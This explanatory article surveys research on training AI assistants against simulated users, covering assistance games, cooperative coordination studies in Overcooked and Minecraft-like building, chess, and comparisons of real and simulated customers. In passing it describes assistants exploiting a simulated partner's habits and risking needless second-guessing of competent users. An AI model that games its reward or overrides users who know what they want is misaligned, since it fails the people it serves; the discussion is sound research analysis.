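# Training AI assistants with simulated people who make human mistakes

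## How an assistant is trained against a simulated principal

An AI assistant's principal is the person whose goals it works toward. The assistant learns by practising on many requests, and developers increasingly have a program make those requests instead of a person. This program, the simulated principal, plays the person, reacts to what the assistant does, and has a goal that the assistant cannot see. Papers on language models call it a user simulator. The technique dates back to at least 2000, when it was used with air-travel information systems, and it now helps developers build chatbots and coding agents. How closely the simulator should resemble a person is still an open question, and a difficult part of it is whether the simulator should also make the mistakes that people make.

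*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming example to show how an assistant can fail by faithfully doing what it was asked. A programmer's Python script stops with a ModuleNotFoundError, which means Python cannot find a package the script needs. The programmer concludes that the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. But the package is already on the machine, and the script is running in a different Python environment, which has its own collection of packages. Reinstalling the package will not fix the error, but an assistant that checks which environment is active can solve the problem.

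If every simulated principal asks for exactly what it needs, the assistant always does well by obeying and gets no practice in checking requests. But if simulated principals are wrong too often, or in ways that no person would be, the assistant could learn to second-guess people who know what they want.

### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe a typical version for language models. One pass through it goes like this:

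1. The training program draws a hidden goal, the thing the principal really wants. Suh and colleagues got theirs by having a language model summarise what real users were after in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT.
2. The simulated principal receives the goal and writes an opening message.
3. The assistant answers. It sees the messages and nothing else. The two alternate until the simulated principal ends the conversation or they reach a limit, here five exchanges.
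4. Two other language models read the whole conversation with the hidden goal beside it, and each gives a mark from 0 to 10. The average is the reward.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that replies like those in the better-scoring conversations become more probable. Then the program draws another goal.

The judges know the goal, but the assistant has to work it out from what the principal writes. If the assistant were told the goal too, it could learn about tasks but hardly anything about people.

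*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in an environment modelled on the block-building game Minecraft. The hidden goal is a blueprint, and the simulated principal places and breaks blocks without speaking. The score is updated after each move, with plus one for a correct block and minus one for a wrong one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the outside judges with the simulated user, who rates each reply from 1 to 5. This cuts the computing needed for training by more than half. The change matters more when the simulated user can be wrong, because a user who believes the package is missing might well give the reinstall a good rating.

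Assistants are trained against simulated people mainly because training takes more conversations than it is practical to hold with real ones. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues had 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and travel-booking systems, but their learner went through 100,000 training cycles to settle on a strategy for a task with only four blanks to fill in (origin, destination, date and time). Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, call learning from scratch with real users impractical for the same reason. Recordings cannot fill the gap, because they show how people reacted to the old system but not how they would react to something new. Simulation is also safer, as Suh and colleagues point out, because it keeps half-trained models away from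 people.

### The loop as a game

Laidlaw and colleagues write the loop down as an assistance game, a game for two players who share a reward though only one of them knows what earns it. At each step the world is in some state $s$. The principal takes an action $a^H$ (H for human), the assistant takes an action $a^R$ (R for robot), and both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the hidden goal. In the building game it is the blueprint, and in a coding task it could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. The principal knows $\theta$. The assistant starts out with no more than a rough idea of which goals are common. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps the pair can expect to collect

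$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\big].$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the principal's policy, its rule for choosing actions given the state and the goal. The assistant's policy, $\pi_R$, can use everything that has happened so far but not $\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over goals, starting states and chance.

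An assistant policy that maximizes $J$ while $\pi_H$ stays fixed is a best response to $\pi_H$. Training aims to find such a policy but sometimes fails badly. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a house-building assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, it ended up contributing practically nothing to the house. If training succeeds, the assistant is a best response to the simulated principal, but it isn't guaranteed to be a good response to anyone else, because it treats that principal's habits as fixed features of its environment and exploits them.

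In an invented example, half of all users need repair A and half need repair B. A simulated principal that never errs asks for A only when it needs A, so if checking takes any effort, the assistant's best response is never to check. Real users who need B, however, ask for A by mistake 40 percent of the time. Out of 100 real users, 50 need A and ask for it, and another 20 need B but ask for A. A request for A is therefore right in 50 of 70 cases, or about 71 percent. An assistant should check whenever the burden of a check that reveals the true fault is less than 29 percent of the harm from a wrong repair. An assistant trained with the flawless principal will not check, because every request in its training was right.

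Schatzmann and colleagues saw this dependence in practice. They trained a booking strategy on each of three simulated users, then tested the strategies on one another's simulated users. The crudest simulated user, a bigram model, chooses each move based only on the system's last one. The strategy trained on it scored 129.9 when tested on the same model, well above the 108.2 that the best hand-designed system had scored with people. The same strategy scored only 62.9 with a more sophisticated simulated user, which had a simple representation of a goal. Strategies trained on the better simulated users showed no such weakness when tested on the bigram model. The bigram users readily contradict themselves because they have no goal, but training on them did not make the strategy more robust, so not every kind of mistake helps. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still calls the gap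 between simulated users and people the major limitation of the method.

### Where the idea came from

Dialogue researchers were the first to train systems against simulated users. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) estimates a model of the user from data, then uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy against that model. Much of the later work keeps these two stages. The simulated film-ticket buyers of Li and colleagues draw a goal at the start and keep an agenda of things still to say, which guarantees consistent behaviour. Designers in this tradition treated contradiction as a defect in the simulator and worked to remove it.

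The theory of assistance developed separately. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) defined hidden-goal decision problems, in which a person picks a goal at the start of each episode (a dish to cook, a folder to open) and the assistant watches the person's actions without seeing the goal. The definition allows the person any policy, which "need not be optimal in any sense". For assistants that learn quickly, though, they assumed people who are close to rational, because someone who acts arbitrarily badly reveals little about the goal. Their proof that such problems are hard in the worst case uses a person whose actions reveal practically nothing until it is too late to help.

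*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second player who also tries to maximise the shared reward, rather than as part of the environment. This gives the person an incentive to teach. In one example, a person makes two items by hand, paperclips or staples, and a robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.55 to this person and a staple 0.45, two paperclips are worth 1.10 and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 more, and to one of each by making 50 of each, its output is worth 49.5 in the first case and 50 in the second. The person therefore does better overall by making one of each, even though that first step is worth slightly less. An observer could easily take this choice for a mistake, so anyone who copies human mistakes directly from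 a record of behaviour risks copying deliberate teaching as well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that humans are prone to misstating their objectives, but the person in their optimal pair of policies does not misstate them. Ten years later, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, model a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. They still leave out bad moves, such as placing a block far from the structure, as exponentially unlikely.

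In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained an assistant with a stand-in for the human, a neural network that learned alongside it. The two played on a small grid where only the network knew whether to collect lemons or plums, and the assistant had to find out by watching. Training took about four million ten-move games (40,000 updates on 100 games each). Ten people then took the network's place and played 20 games each with the assistant. They scored 4.2 on average, compared with 3.8 alone, while the assistant and the network scored 4.6. The gap between people and the network came from the 12 percent of games in which the assistant went after the wrong fruit. In the rest, it coordinated with people as well as it did with the network.

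### Misstated goals, contradictions and false beliefs

A misstated goal is a request that omits part of the hidden goal or gets it wrong, as when someone asks to book a film for two and forgets that a friend is coming. A contradiction is a pair of statements or choices by one principal that cannot both fit one fixed goal. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 on the thirtieth day. A false belief is a mistaken belief about the task or the world that shapes the request, like the programmer's belief in the missing package.

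These overlap, since the programmer's false belief leads directly to a misstated goal. The cause of a mistake matters for training because it affects how the person answers the assistant's questions. The person who forgot the friend will probably remember when asked how many tickets to book, but the programmer will still say the package is missing when asked.

Both players in the basic assistance game see the true state $s$, so a designer has to add any false beliefs. Evans and colleagues do this by giving the person a probability distribution over states instead of the state itself.

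Mistakes also differ in whether they are random or systematic. Random errors fall in no particular direction, so they average out over many observations. For example, a person who means seven o'clock might type six one day and eight another. Systematic errors recur in the same direction, so more observations do not remove them. Evans and colleagues mention the smoker who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose a person wants some quantity $\theta$ and each observation shows $\theta + b + \varepsilon$, where $b$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $n$ observations, the noise in the average shrinks like $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, while $b$ stays the same. With more data, a system that treats all error as noise therefore grows more confident in the wrong answer, such as that the smoker wants to smoke.

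Researchers have long added random errors to simulated users. Li and colleagues drop or garble some of what their simulated user says, to imitate a system that mishears. These errors change the message the assistant receives, but the simulated user still knows exactly what it wants.

### Build the mistakes in, or keep the partner clean

The argument for simulating mistakes follows almost directly from the idea of a best response. People will ask for the wrong thing, and an assistant that has never encountered this in training learns to trust requests more than it should. Training should therefore include mistaken requests, because the program stores the simulated person's hidden goal and can reward the assistant for reaching it despite the request. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) formalizes this idea with an assistant that starts out not knowing two sets of parameters,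 one for what the agent it helps wants and one for how that agent is biased, and has to plan its advice under uncertainty about both.

Someone can accept that users make mistakes and still prefer to train an assistant with a simulated person who makes none. They may worry that the simulated mistakes are guesses about people, and that an assistant trained to respond optimally will exploit a wrong guess as readily as a right one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) supports a similar caution about reading too much into people's behavior, though it concerns teaching rather than error. It proves that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes people literally when they are trying to teach does better than one that looks for teaching when there is none.

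Training with clean partners has also worked reasonably well in practice. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues trained a dialogue strategy on a simulated user that follows an agenda, and the strategy was highly competitive in an extensive study with human subjects. Li and colleagues use the simulator as a starting point, after which the assistant continues learning from real users. Woodward and colleagues suggest training the assistant with a population of partners so that it cannot rely on the particular habits of one.

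How much it helps to train with more varied partners depends on why the assistant fails. The people in the fruit game may have made no mistakes and only moved differently from the network the assistant was used to. Training with a wider range of competent partners could plausibly have fixed that. It would not prepare an assistant for the programmer with the ModuleNotFoundError, because no competent partner asks for that reinstall. Later interaction with real people would expose the assistant to such requests, but there would be no record of each person's hidden goal to score the assistant against. The score would have to come from another source, quite possibly the programmer who still thinks the package is missing.

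## What goes wrong when the simulated principal is too competent

An assistant that practises only with a near-perfect partner can misjudge people in two ways. It may treat every move as deliberate and find meaning in accidents. It may also rely on its partner to make the best move available, which people often fail to do.

### Reading too much into a move

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan illustrate the first problem using the example of a robot that watches someone walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, an ordinary walker is equally likely to take either route, while a walker who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes an ordinary walker, it puts the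 chance that grass is forbidden at two in three. If it assumes a teacher, it concludes that grass is certainly forbidden. When the walker is actually ordinary, that conclusion is wrong one time in three.

Their proof that expecting a teacher is the riskier assumption is short. Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff that a person $H$ and a robot $R$ share. Call the ordinary person $H_{\text{plain}}$ and the robot's best response to that person $R_{\text{plain}}$. A teacher, $H_{\text{teach}}$, does at least as well with $R_{\text{plain}}$ as the ordinary person does, and $R_{\text{teach}}$ is the best response to the teacher. Then

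$$U(H_{\text{teach}}, R_{\text{teach}}) \ge U(H_{\text{teach}}, R_{\text{plain}}) \ge U(H_{\text{plain}}, R_{\text{plain}}) \ge U(H_{\text{plain}}, R_{\text{teach}}).$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects, and the middle step holds because teaching helps. The robot that expects a teacher therefore gets the best of the four results if the person does teach and the worst if they don't.

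Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on recordings of 60 people moving through a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. Some people played only for themselves, and the others knew a learner would watch. The robot designed for people who aren't teaching worked out the colours more accurately with both groups, though the difference was not significant for those trying to teach. One reason is that only 70 percent of the would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. When the researchers simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot designed for teachers fell to 90 percent. That is still too high to explain its poor results with real people, who must have departed from the model in other ways too.

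A near-perfect simulated principal causes much the same problem. If it never makes a pointless move, an assistant does best in training by drawing a firm conclusion from every move.

### Counting on the best move

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out that in competitive games, an AI that expects perfect play from its opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In one of their examples, the AI picks a move that should earn 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it attempts a joint plan worth 8, but its partner takes the wrong branch and both end up with 1. They suggest that this difference is why self-play, where a program learns by playing with copies of itself, works so well in games like Go but can produce poor teammates.

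To test the idea, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks have 400 time steps to make and serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Both cooks know what earns points, so nobody can misstate a goal, but an agent can still wrongly predict what the other cook will do next.

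Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, some in a population of three that played with one another, and some with a clone, a network that imitates recorded games between people. They then tested the agents with a second clone, made from separate recordings, which stood in for an unfamiliar person. The self-play and population agents scored very well with the partners they had trained with and far worse with the stand-in. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the stand-in is a weaker player, but an agent trained with the stand-in itself did much better, so the training caused most of the drop.

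In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It waited for its partner to deliver the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

The pattern also held with 60 people, though less strongly. The agent that practised with a clone beat the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. People, unlike the stand-in, can work out what a stubborn partner wants and adjust to it, so they probably hid some of the self-play agents' faults. The researchers left out 41 games, many of them with participants who mostly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

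Competent partners also caused problems during training. In most kitchens, an agent trained with a competent clone from the start let the clone earn the points and never learned to cook properly. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the clone.

### Half-trained partners

Recording people is expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got weak players without it by saving copies of agents before they finished training. They trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and kept three snapshots of each: one before any training, one at about half its final score, and one fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 snapshots as partners. To find out which part of the method mattered, they also trained agents with other pools of partners and counted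 the soups each pair delivered per game.

| Training pool | With a clone of human play | With an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, three snapshots each | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| The same, with varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| 32 fully trained agents | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 fully trained agents, varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |

Varied network designs help when every partner is skilled, but the early snapshots help much more. Training with just four agents, at three snapshots each, led to 8.4 deliveries with the clone, so these 12 partners of mixed skill were better preparation than 32 skilled partners of varied design.

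In a study with 114 people, each playing 20 one-minute games, the agent from the mixed-skill pool delivered more soups than any other agent tested, including one trained with a clone of human play, as in the earlier work. Participants also preferred the mixed-skill agent, though only narrowly over the clone-trained one. One likely reason for its success is that people in this game stand still much of the time. Fully trained agents almost never do, so an agent trained only with skilled partners has almost no experience of it.

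An untrained network does not fail the way a person does, so this result is good evidence that an agent can learn to cope with people without seeing realistic mistakes. It is weaker evidence that realistic mistakes don't help, because the clone-trained agent had only one partner, built from half of 25 recorded games, while the agent it was compared with had 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

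### Partners who want something else

Half-trained partners play worse than fully trained ones, but they are still learning to maximize the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so every agent that plays for points settles on onions. If a person prefers tomatoes anyway, an agent trained with such partners tends to drop onions into the person's half-filled pot and spoil the soup.

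To fix this, they gave the training partners hidden preferences. Each partner received its own randomly chosen rewards for events such as picking up a tomato or putting down a dish, while the agent in training earned the ordinary score. After removing near-duplicates, they mixed these partners with an equal number of skilled ones. Every method compared had a final pool of 36 partners, so pool size cannot explain the results.

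Paired with clones of human players in three onion-only kitchens, the new agent did slightly better than the others in one and about the same in two. With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in the pot and was not in the training pool, it scored 277.9, while the other methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. In a study with 60 people, the new agent was the only one that ever added tomatoes correctly to a pot that already held some, and it spoiled fewer pots. When people chose onions, it scored about as well as the other agents despite its extra flexibility.

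Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it optimal. Someone who leaves dishes on the counter by mistake looks the same as someone who enjoys putting them there. That makes preferences a convenient way to generate odd behaviour, but an assistant needs to tell a preference from a mistake. A simulated programmer who likes reinstalling packages would make the same request as one who wrongly thinks a package is missing, but would be satisfied with the result.

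### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building experiments bear more directly on realism, because each assistant trained with only one simulated person. They made eight simulated builders. Two only maximise reward. One of these learned by PPO with some added randomness, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational, and the other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with a search through possible future moves. Three others imitate recordings of five people working on 18 houses, either alone or with an experienced helper. The last three combine each imitator with search, so that they act like the recorded people but make steadier progress.

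The researchers measured how well each builder model predicted real people's actions using cross entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. Lower values mean better predictions. The figures here are for people building alone.

| Simulated builder | Cross entropy | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
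| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, solo recordings | 2.11 | 30% |
| Imitation, recordings with a helper | 2.13 | 40% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus planning, solo recordings | 2.18 | 66% |
| Imitation plus planning, recordings with a helper | 2.25 | 74% |
| Imitation plus planning, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | n/a | 80% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 1.89 means that the model typically gave about a 15 percent chance to the person's next action. The PPO builder typically gave it about a one in 200,000 chance. The game has roughly 20,000 possible actions, and giving them all equal probability would score about 9.9, so the PPO builder predicts people worse than random guessing does. It gives high probability to moves that people do not make, and the added randomness does not fix that.

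Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each builder and tested it with all the others, playing 100 games per pair. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising builders did worst, and those trained with the imitation-plus-planning builders did best. This is the clearest sign so far that training with an over-competent simulated principal produces a worse assistant, but the test is somewhat biased towards that result. Six of the eight builders came from the same 18 recordings, so an assistant trained with one of those six was tested with several builders closely related to its training partner. The reward-maximising builders also finish about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, which may leave an assistant little time to practise helping.

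Choosing a simulated principal by predictive accuracy alone is risky. Pure imitation of all the recordings had the lowest cross entropy but did not produce the best assistant. The imitators accumulate small errors as they play, and they build much more slowly than people. Milli and Dragan had already shown that a better predictor can be less useful. They constructed a small data set where one model of a person makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another model does, yet is worse at recovering the person's goals. The first model predicts better where the behaviour makes the goal obvious anyway, and it is less informative where the goals are hard to tell apart.

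Of the eight assistants, only the one trained with the imitation-plus-planning builder that used all the recordings was tested with real people. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. The first time was practice. They then built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they gave the main assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the main assistant than on their own. Several liked that it learned from corrections, breaking the other wrong blocks after they had broken one or two. The study supports the training method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the choice of simulated builder, because the assistants trained with PPO and AlphaZero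 builders were not tested with people.

### Weak partners in chess

Chess has unusually good models of human error. Maia is a family of programs trained on tens of millions of human games to imitate players at a given level. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired a strong engine with a version of Maia that plays like someone in roughly the bottom fifth of Lichess players. A coin toss before each move decides which of them plays it, and they cannot communicate. The strong engine therefore has to leave positions that its weak partner can handle.

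They built one engine that looks two half-moves ahead and allows for the chance that Maia will make the next move. Paired with Maia, it took 66.5 percent of the points against a team of Maia and Leela, a superhuman engine. In ordinary chess against Leela, it took only 14 percent. Per move, it gave away 0.21 percentage points more winning probability than Leela did, but its partner gave away 0.84 points less than Leela's partner. Some of the gain came from luring the opposing Maia into blunders, which has no counterpart when an AI assists a person.

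Designing for a weak partner has drawbacks too. Engines built for a stronger Maia, at about the level of a good club player, also did well with the weak one. Engines built for the weak Maia did not always do well with the stronger one, probably because they relied on blunders that it did not make. An assistant trained with a very weak principal could similarly plan around mistakes that its user would never make.

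The most telling test replaced Maia with a weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, set to play at the same strength. Engines built for one of these partners lost when paired with the other. Both partners were equally weak, so the result depended on the kind of mistake they made. The match doesn't have to be exact, because engines built around a generic Maia still won with 18 of 23 models of individual players, though by smaller margins. All of these games were played without human players.

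### Variety or human-like error

Human-like partners may help only because they add variety. Carroll and colleagues considered a version of this objection, in which a clone plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so its partner learns to handle more situations, and it may not matter whether the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because one of their agents, a planner that makes a fresh plan from whatever situation it is in, should have coped with unfamiliar situations but still did badly with the stand-in for a person. This is a fair answer about variety in situations but a less convincing one about variety in partners, since their only varied pool had three agents that had all learned to play together.

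Later results have strengthened the case for variety. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), an agent trained with a wide range of suboptimal partners that were not modelled on people. It still coordinated well with real people and collided with them less often than competing agents did. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the surroundings as well as the partners, much like an experiment Carroll and colleagues had wanted to run. Its agent beat earlier methods when playing with clones of people.

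But adding partners does not always add useful variety. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners that do only part of the job, such as fetching and serving soup without loading the pot. Agents trained by self-play, or with a pool of half-trained partners like that of Strouse and colleagues, concentrated on plating and did little when their partner was already plating. With the partner that only fetched and served, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot in 50 games. An agent trained with a more deliberately varied population put in about five per game. Yu and colleagues likewise found that the agent performed worse when near-duplicates were left in the pool, even though the pool was larger.

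An agent also has to update its estimate of a partner during play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a test in which the partner changes partway through the game. A version of the agent that relied too heavily on its early estimate lost reward in the second half. A person who notices a mistake and changes course could cause the same problem.

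To separate the effects of variety and human-like error, an experiment has to change one and hold the other fixed. In their snapshot comparison, Strouse and colleagues kept the number of independently trained agents at 32 and varied their skill. The result shows that incompetence adds something that more skilled partners do not, but it is weak evidence about human-likeness because none of the partners resembled people. Yu and colleagues kept the pool size fixed and varied the partners' goals. The benefit was large with a partner whose behaviour was missing from the other pools, and small with the clones.

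The chess test comes closest to isolating the effect of the kind of mistake, since it uses one partner at a time and holds playing strength equal. The building game also uses one simulated person at a time, but its builders differ in speed as well as realism. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that an imitator can learn a mixture of several people's styles, so the more realistic builders may have been more varied too.

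Broad variety among the simulated people seems to provide most of the benefit when an assistant is learning timing and movement in a kitchen. Variety is less likely to be enough when the assistant has to decide which requests to check, because a pool of arbitrary errors will probably not match how often people make each request by mistake.

A direct test would use two pools of simulated principals with equal skill and equal variety. One pool would make mistakes where people make them, and the other would make the same mistakes equally often but at random. Real people would then work with assistants trained on each pool. None of these experiments ran such a test, which would require a record of which mistakes people make and when.

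## Finding out which mistakes real people make

A useful record of mistakes pairs what each person asked for with what they needed. Ordinary chat logs contain only the requests. To learn what people needed, researchers can give them a written goal, or let them bring their own goals and ask them to explain what they want. A written goal makes mistakes easy to spot, but those mistakes can come from skimming the instructions, which is different from misjudging one's own needs.

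### From recorded sessions to error rates

The first step is to record whole sessions from the kinds of people and tasks the assistant will serve, including sessions that went well, because a collection of failures leaves out every mistake that somebody caught in time. The recordings also need to include relevant facts from outside the conversation. For example, the programmer's request to reinstall a package looks sensible until a reader sees which environment the script was using.

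Readers then compare each request with what the person needed and note what a literal answer would have left undone. They sort these gaps by cause, using the person's later replies to tell a forgotten detail from a false belief. Contradictions are harder to sort because people also change their minds for good reasons. For example, a customer who asks for the cheapest flight may pick a more expensive one after learning that the cheapest has a six-hour stopover.

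Anyone estimating how often a mistake occurs has to count sound requests as well as mistaken ones. The most useful figure for training is how often each kind of request is wrong, because that determines whether that kind is worth checking.

Reading sessions by hand is slow, so a language model may have to do much of the sorting, and its own errors then distort the count. Suppose it flags a share $h$ of the mistaken requests and a share $f$ of the sound ones. If a share $p$ of all requests are mistaken, it will flag $q = hp + f(1-p)$ of them, so the true rate is

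$$p = \frac{q - f}{h - f}.$$

The correction can be large. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to reject poor-quality conversations and compared its verdicts on 51 conversations with a researcher's. GPT-5 rejected 9 of the 11 that the researcher rejected ($h = 0.82$) and 6 of the 40 that the researcher accepted ($f = 0.15$). If a judge with those error rates flagged 30 percent of requests as mistaken, the true rate would be about 22 percent.

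It also matters when people make mistakes, because an assistant that expects every mistake in the opening message will stop checking too early. *TellOnce* (2026) shows how to record timing in a small data set, although the data covers people's corrections of a coding agent and not their own mistakes. It contains 357 moments when one of five AI researchers corrected the agent and 433 similar moments when the researcher let it carry on. A simulated user stayed silent at 94 percent of the moments when the real user had, but it had more trouble recovering the exact preference behind a correction. This kind of test needs the silent moments, but they can't be used to estimate how often people correct the agent, because the number included was chosen.

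### Real and simulated customers

Two research groups had real people play the customer in τ-bench, a standard test that normally uses a simulated one. In the test, an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. Each customer follows written instructions, and at the end a program checks whether the database matches the expected result.

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people attempting each task. The agent was always GPT-5.2. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. Most were role-played simulators, which are general-purpose models prompted to act as a user. Four were fine-tuned simulators, which were further trained to imitate users or people more generally.

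The simulators were mostly too polite and too forthcoming. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 percent of its messages contained a polite expression such as "please", compared with 15.3 percent of people's messages. Only 1.0 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent for people. When asked for a name and ZIP code, one person returning an air purifier typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences. The person needed eight turns to finish, and GPT-4o needed three. UserLM-8B, a fine-tuned simulator, averaged 4.8 identifying details per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.

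To combine many such comparisons, Zhou and colleagues scored each one on a scale from 0 to 100. If a feature has the value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

GPT-4o scored about 7 for short messages and 48 for politeness. An overall index averages such scores with measures of how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers, and the ratings those customers give, match the results with real people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, and separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

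The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. It did worse with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions.

Most of these measures describe style, such as terseness, rather than mistakes. The study may also undercount mistakes, because it kept only conversations that the GPT-5 judge accepted. The judge was instructed to check that participants followed their task and didn't invent facts, so it may have removed some errors that a realistic simulator should copy. The database check is also an imperfect guide to what the customer needed. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check. Some may have overlooked an error, but others may have accepted a reasonable solution that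 the check did not allow for.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the simulated customer more realistic by changing its prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on the same tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people, and emotional messages fell despite the instruction to show frustration. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one model, so other prompts might do better, but a designer who asks for mistakes without data on how often people make them could easily overshoot in the same way.

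### Who caused the failure

The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), looked more directly at mistakes. Its participants were recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and formed nine groups, eight of about 40 people and one of 22. Each person attempted four of 18 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, and GPT-4o also played the simulated customers.

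The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible for the failure | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

These shares cover only failed conversations, but building a simulator requires knowing how often mistakes happen in all conversations. About 55 percent of conversations with people failed, as did 50 percent of those with simulated customers. Multiplying these failure rates by the shares above, customers contributed to a failure in roughly two in five human conversations and one in five simulated ones. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers matched the failed conversations on task difficulty instead of sampling them at random. It also misses every mistake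 that the agent recovered from. Still, the simulated customers made plenty of mistakes, so a simulator can make many errors without making the ones people make.

With only 45 conversations on each side, the margin of error on each of the larger shares is about 14 percentage points. The broad contrast probably holds, but the exact percentages are a poor target for tuning a simulator.

Like Zhou and colleagues, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers were more polite than people. Polite expressions appeared in 39.2 percent of simulated customers' messages and 19.9 percent of people's. But the simulated customers did not write much more, averaging 13.4 words per message, compared with 11 to 15 for the various groups of people. GPT-4o may produce a normal average length while almost never writing the very short messages that people often send.

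The agent's success varied with dialect. It completed 50.6 percent of tasks for White participants who mainly spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent for Black participants who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points (52.1 against 33.4 percent), though one of these two groups was the smallest in the study. Success rates for younger adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5 to 46.2 percent and did not differ significantly between countries.

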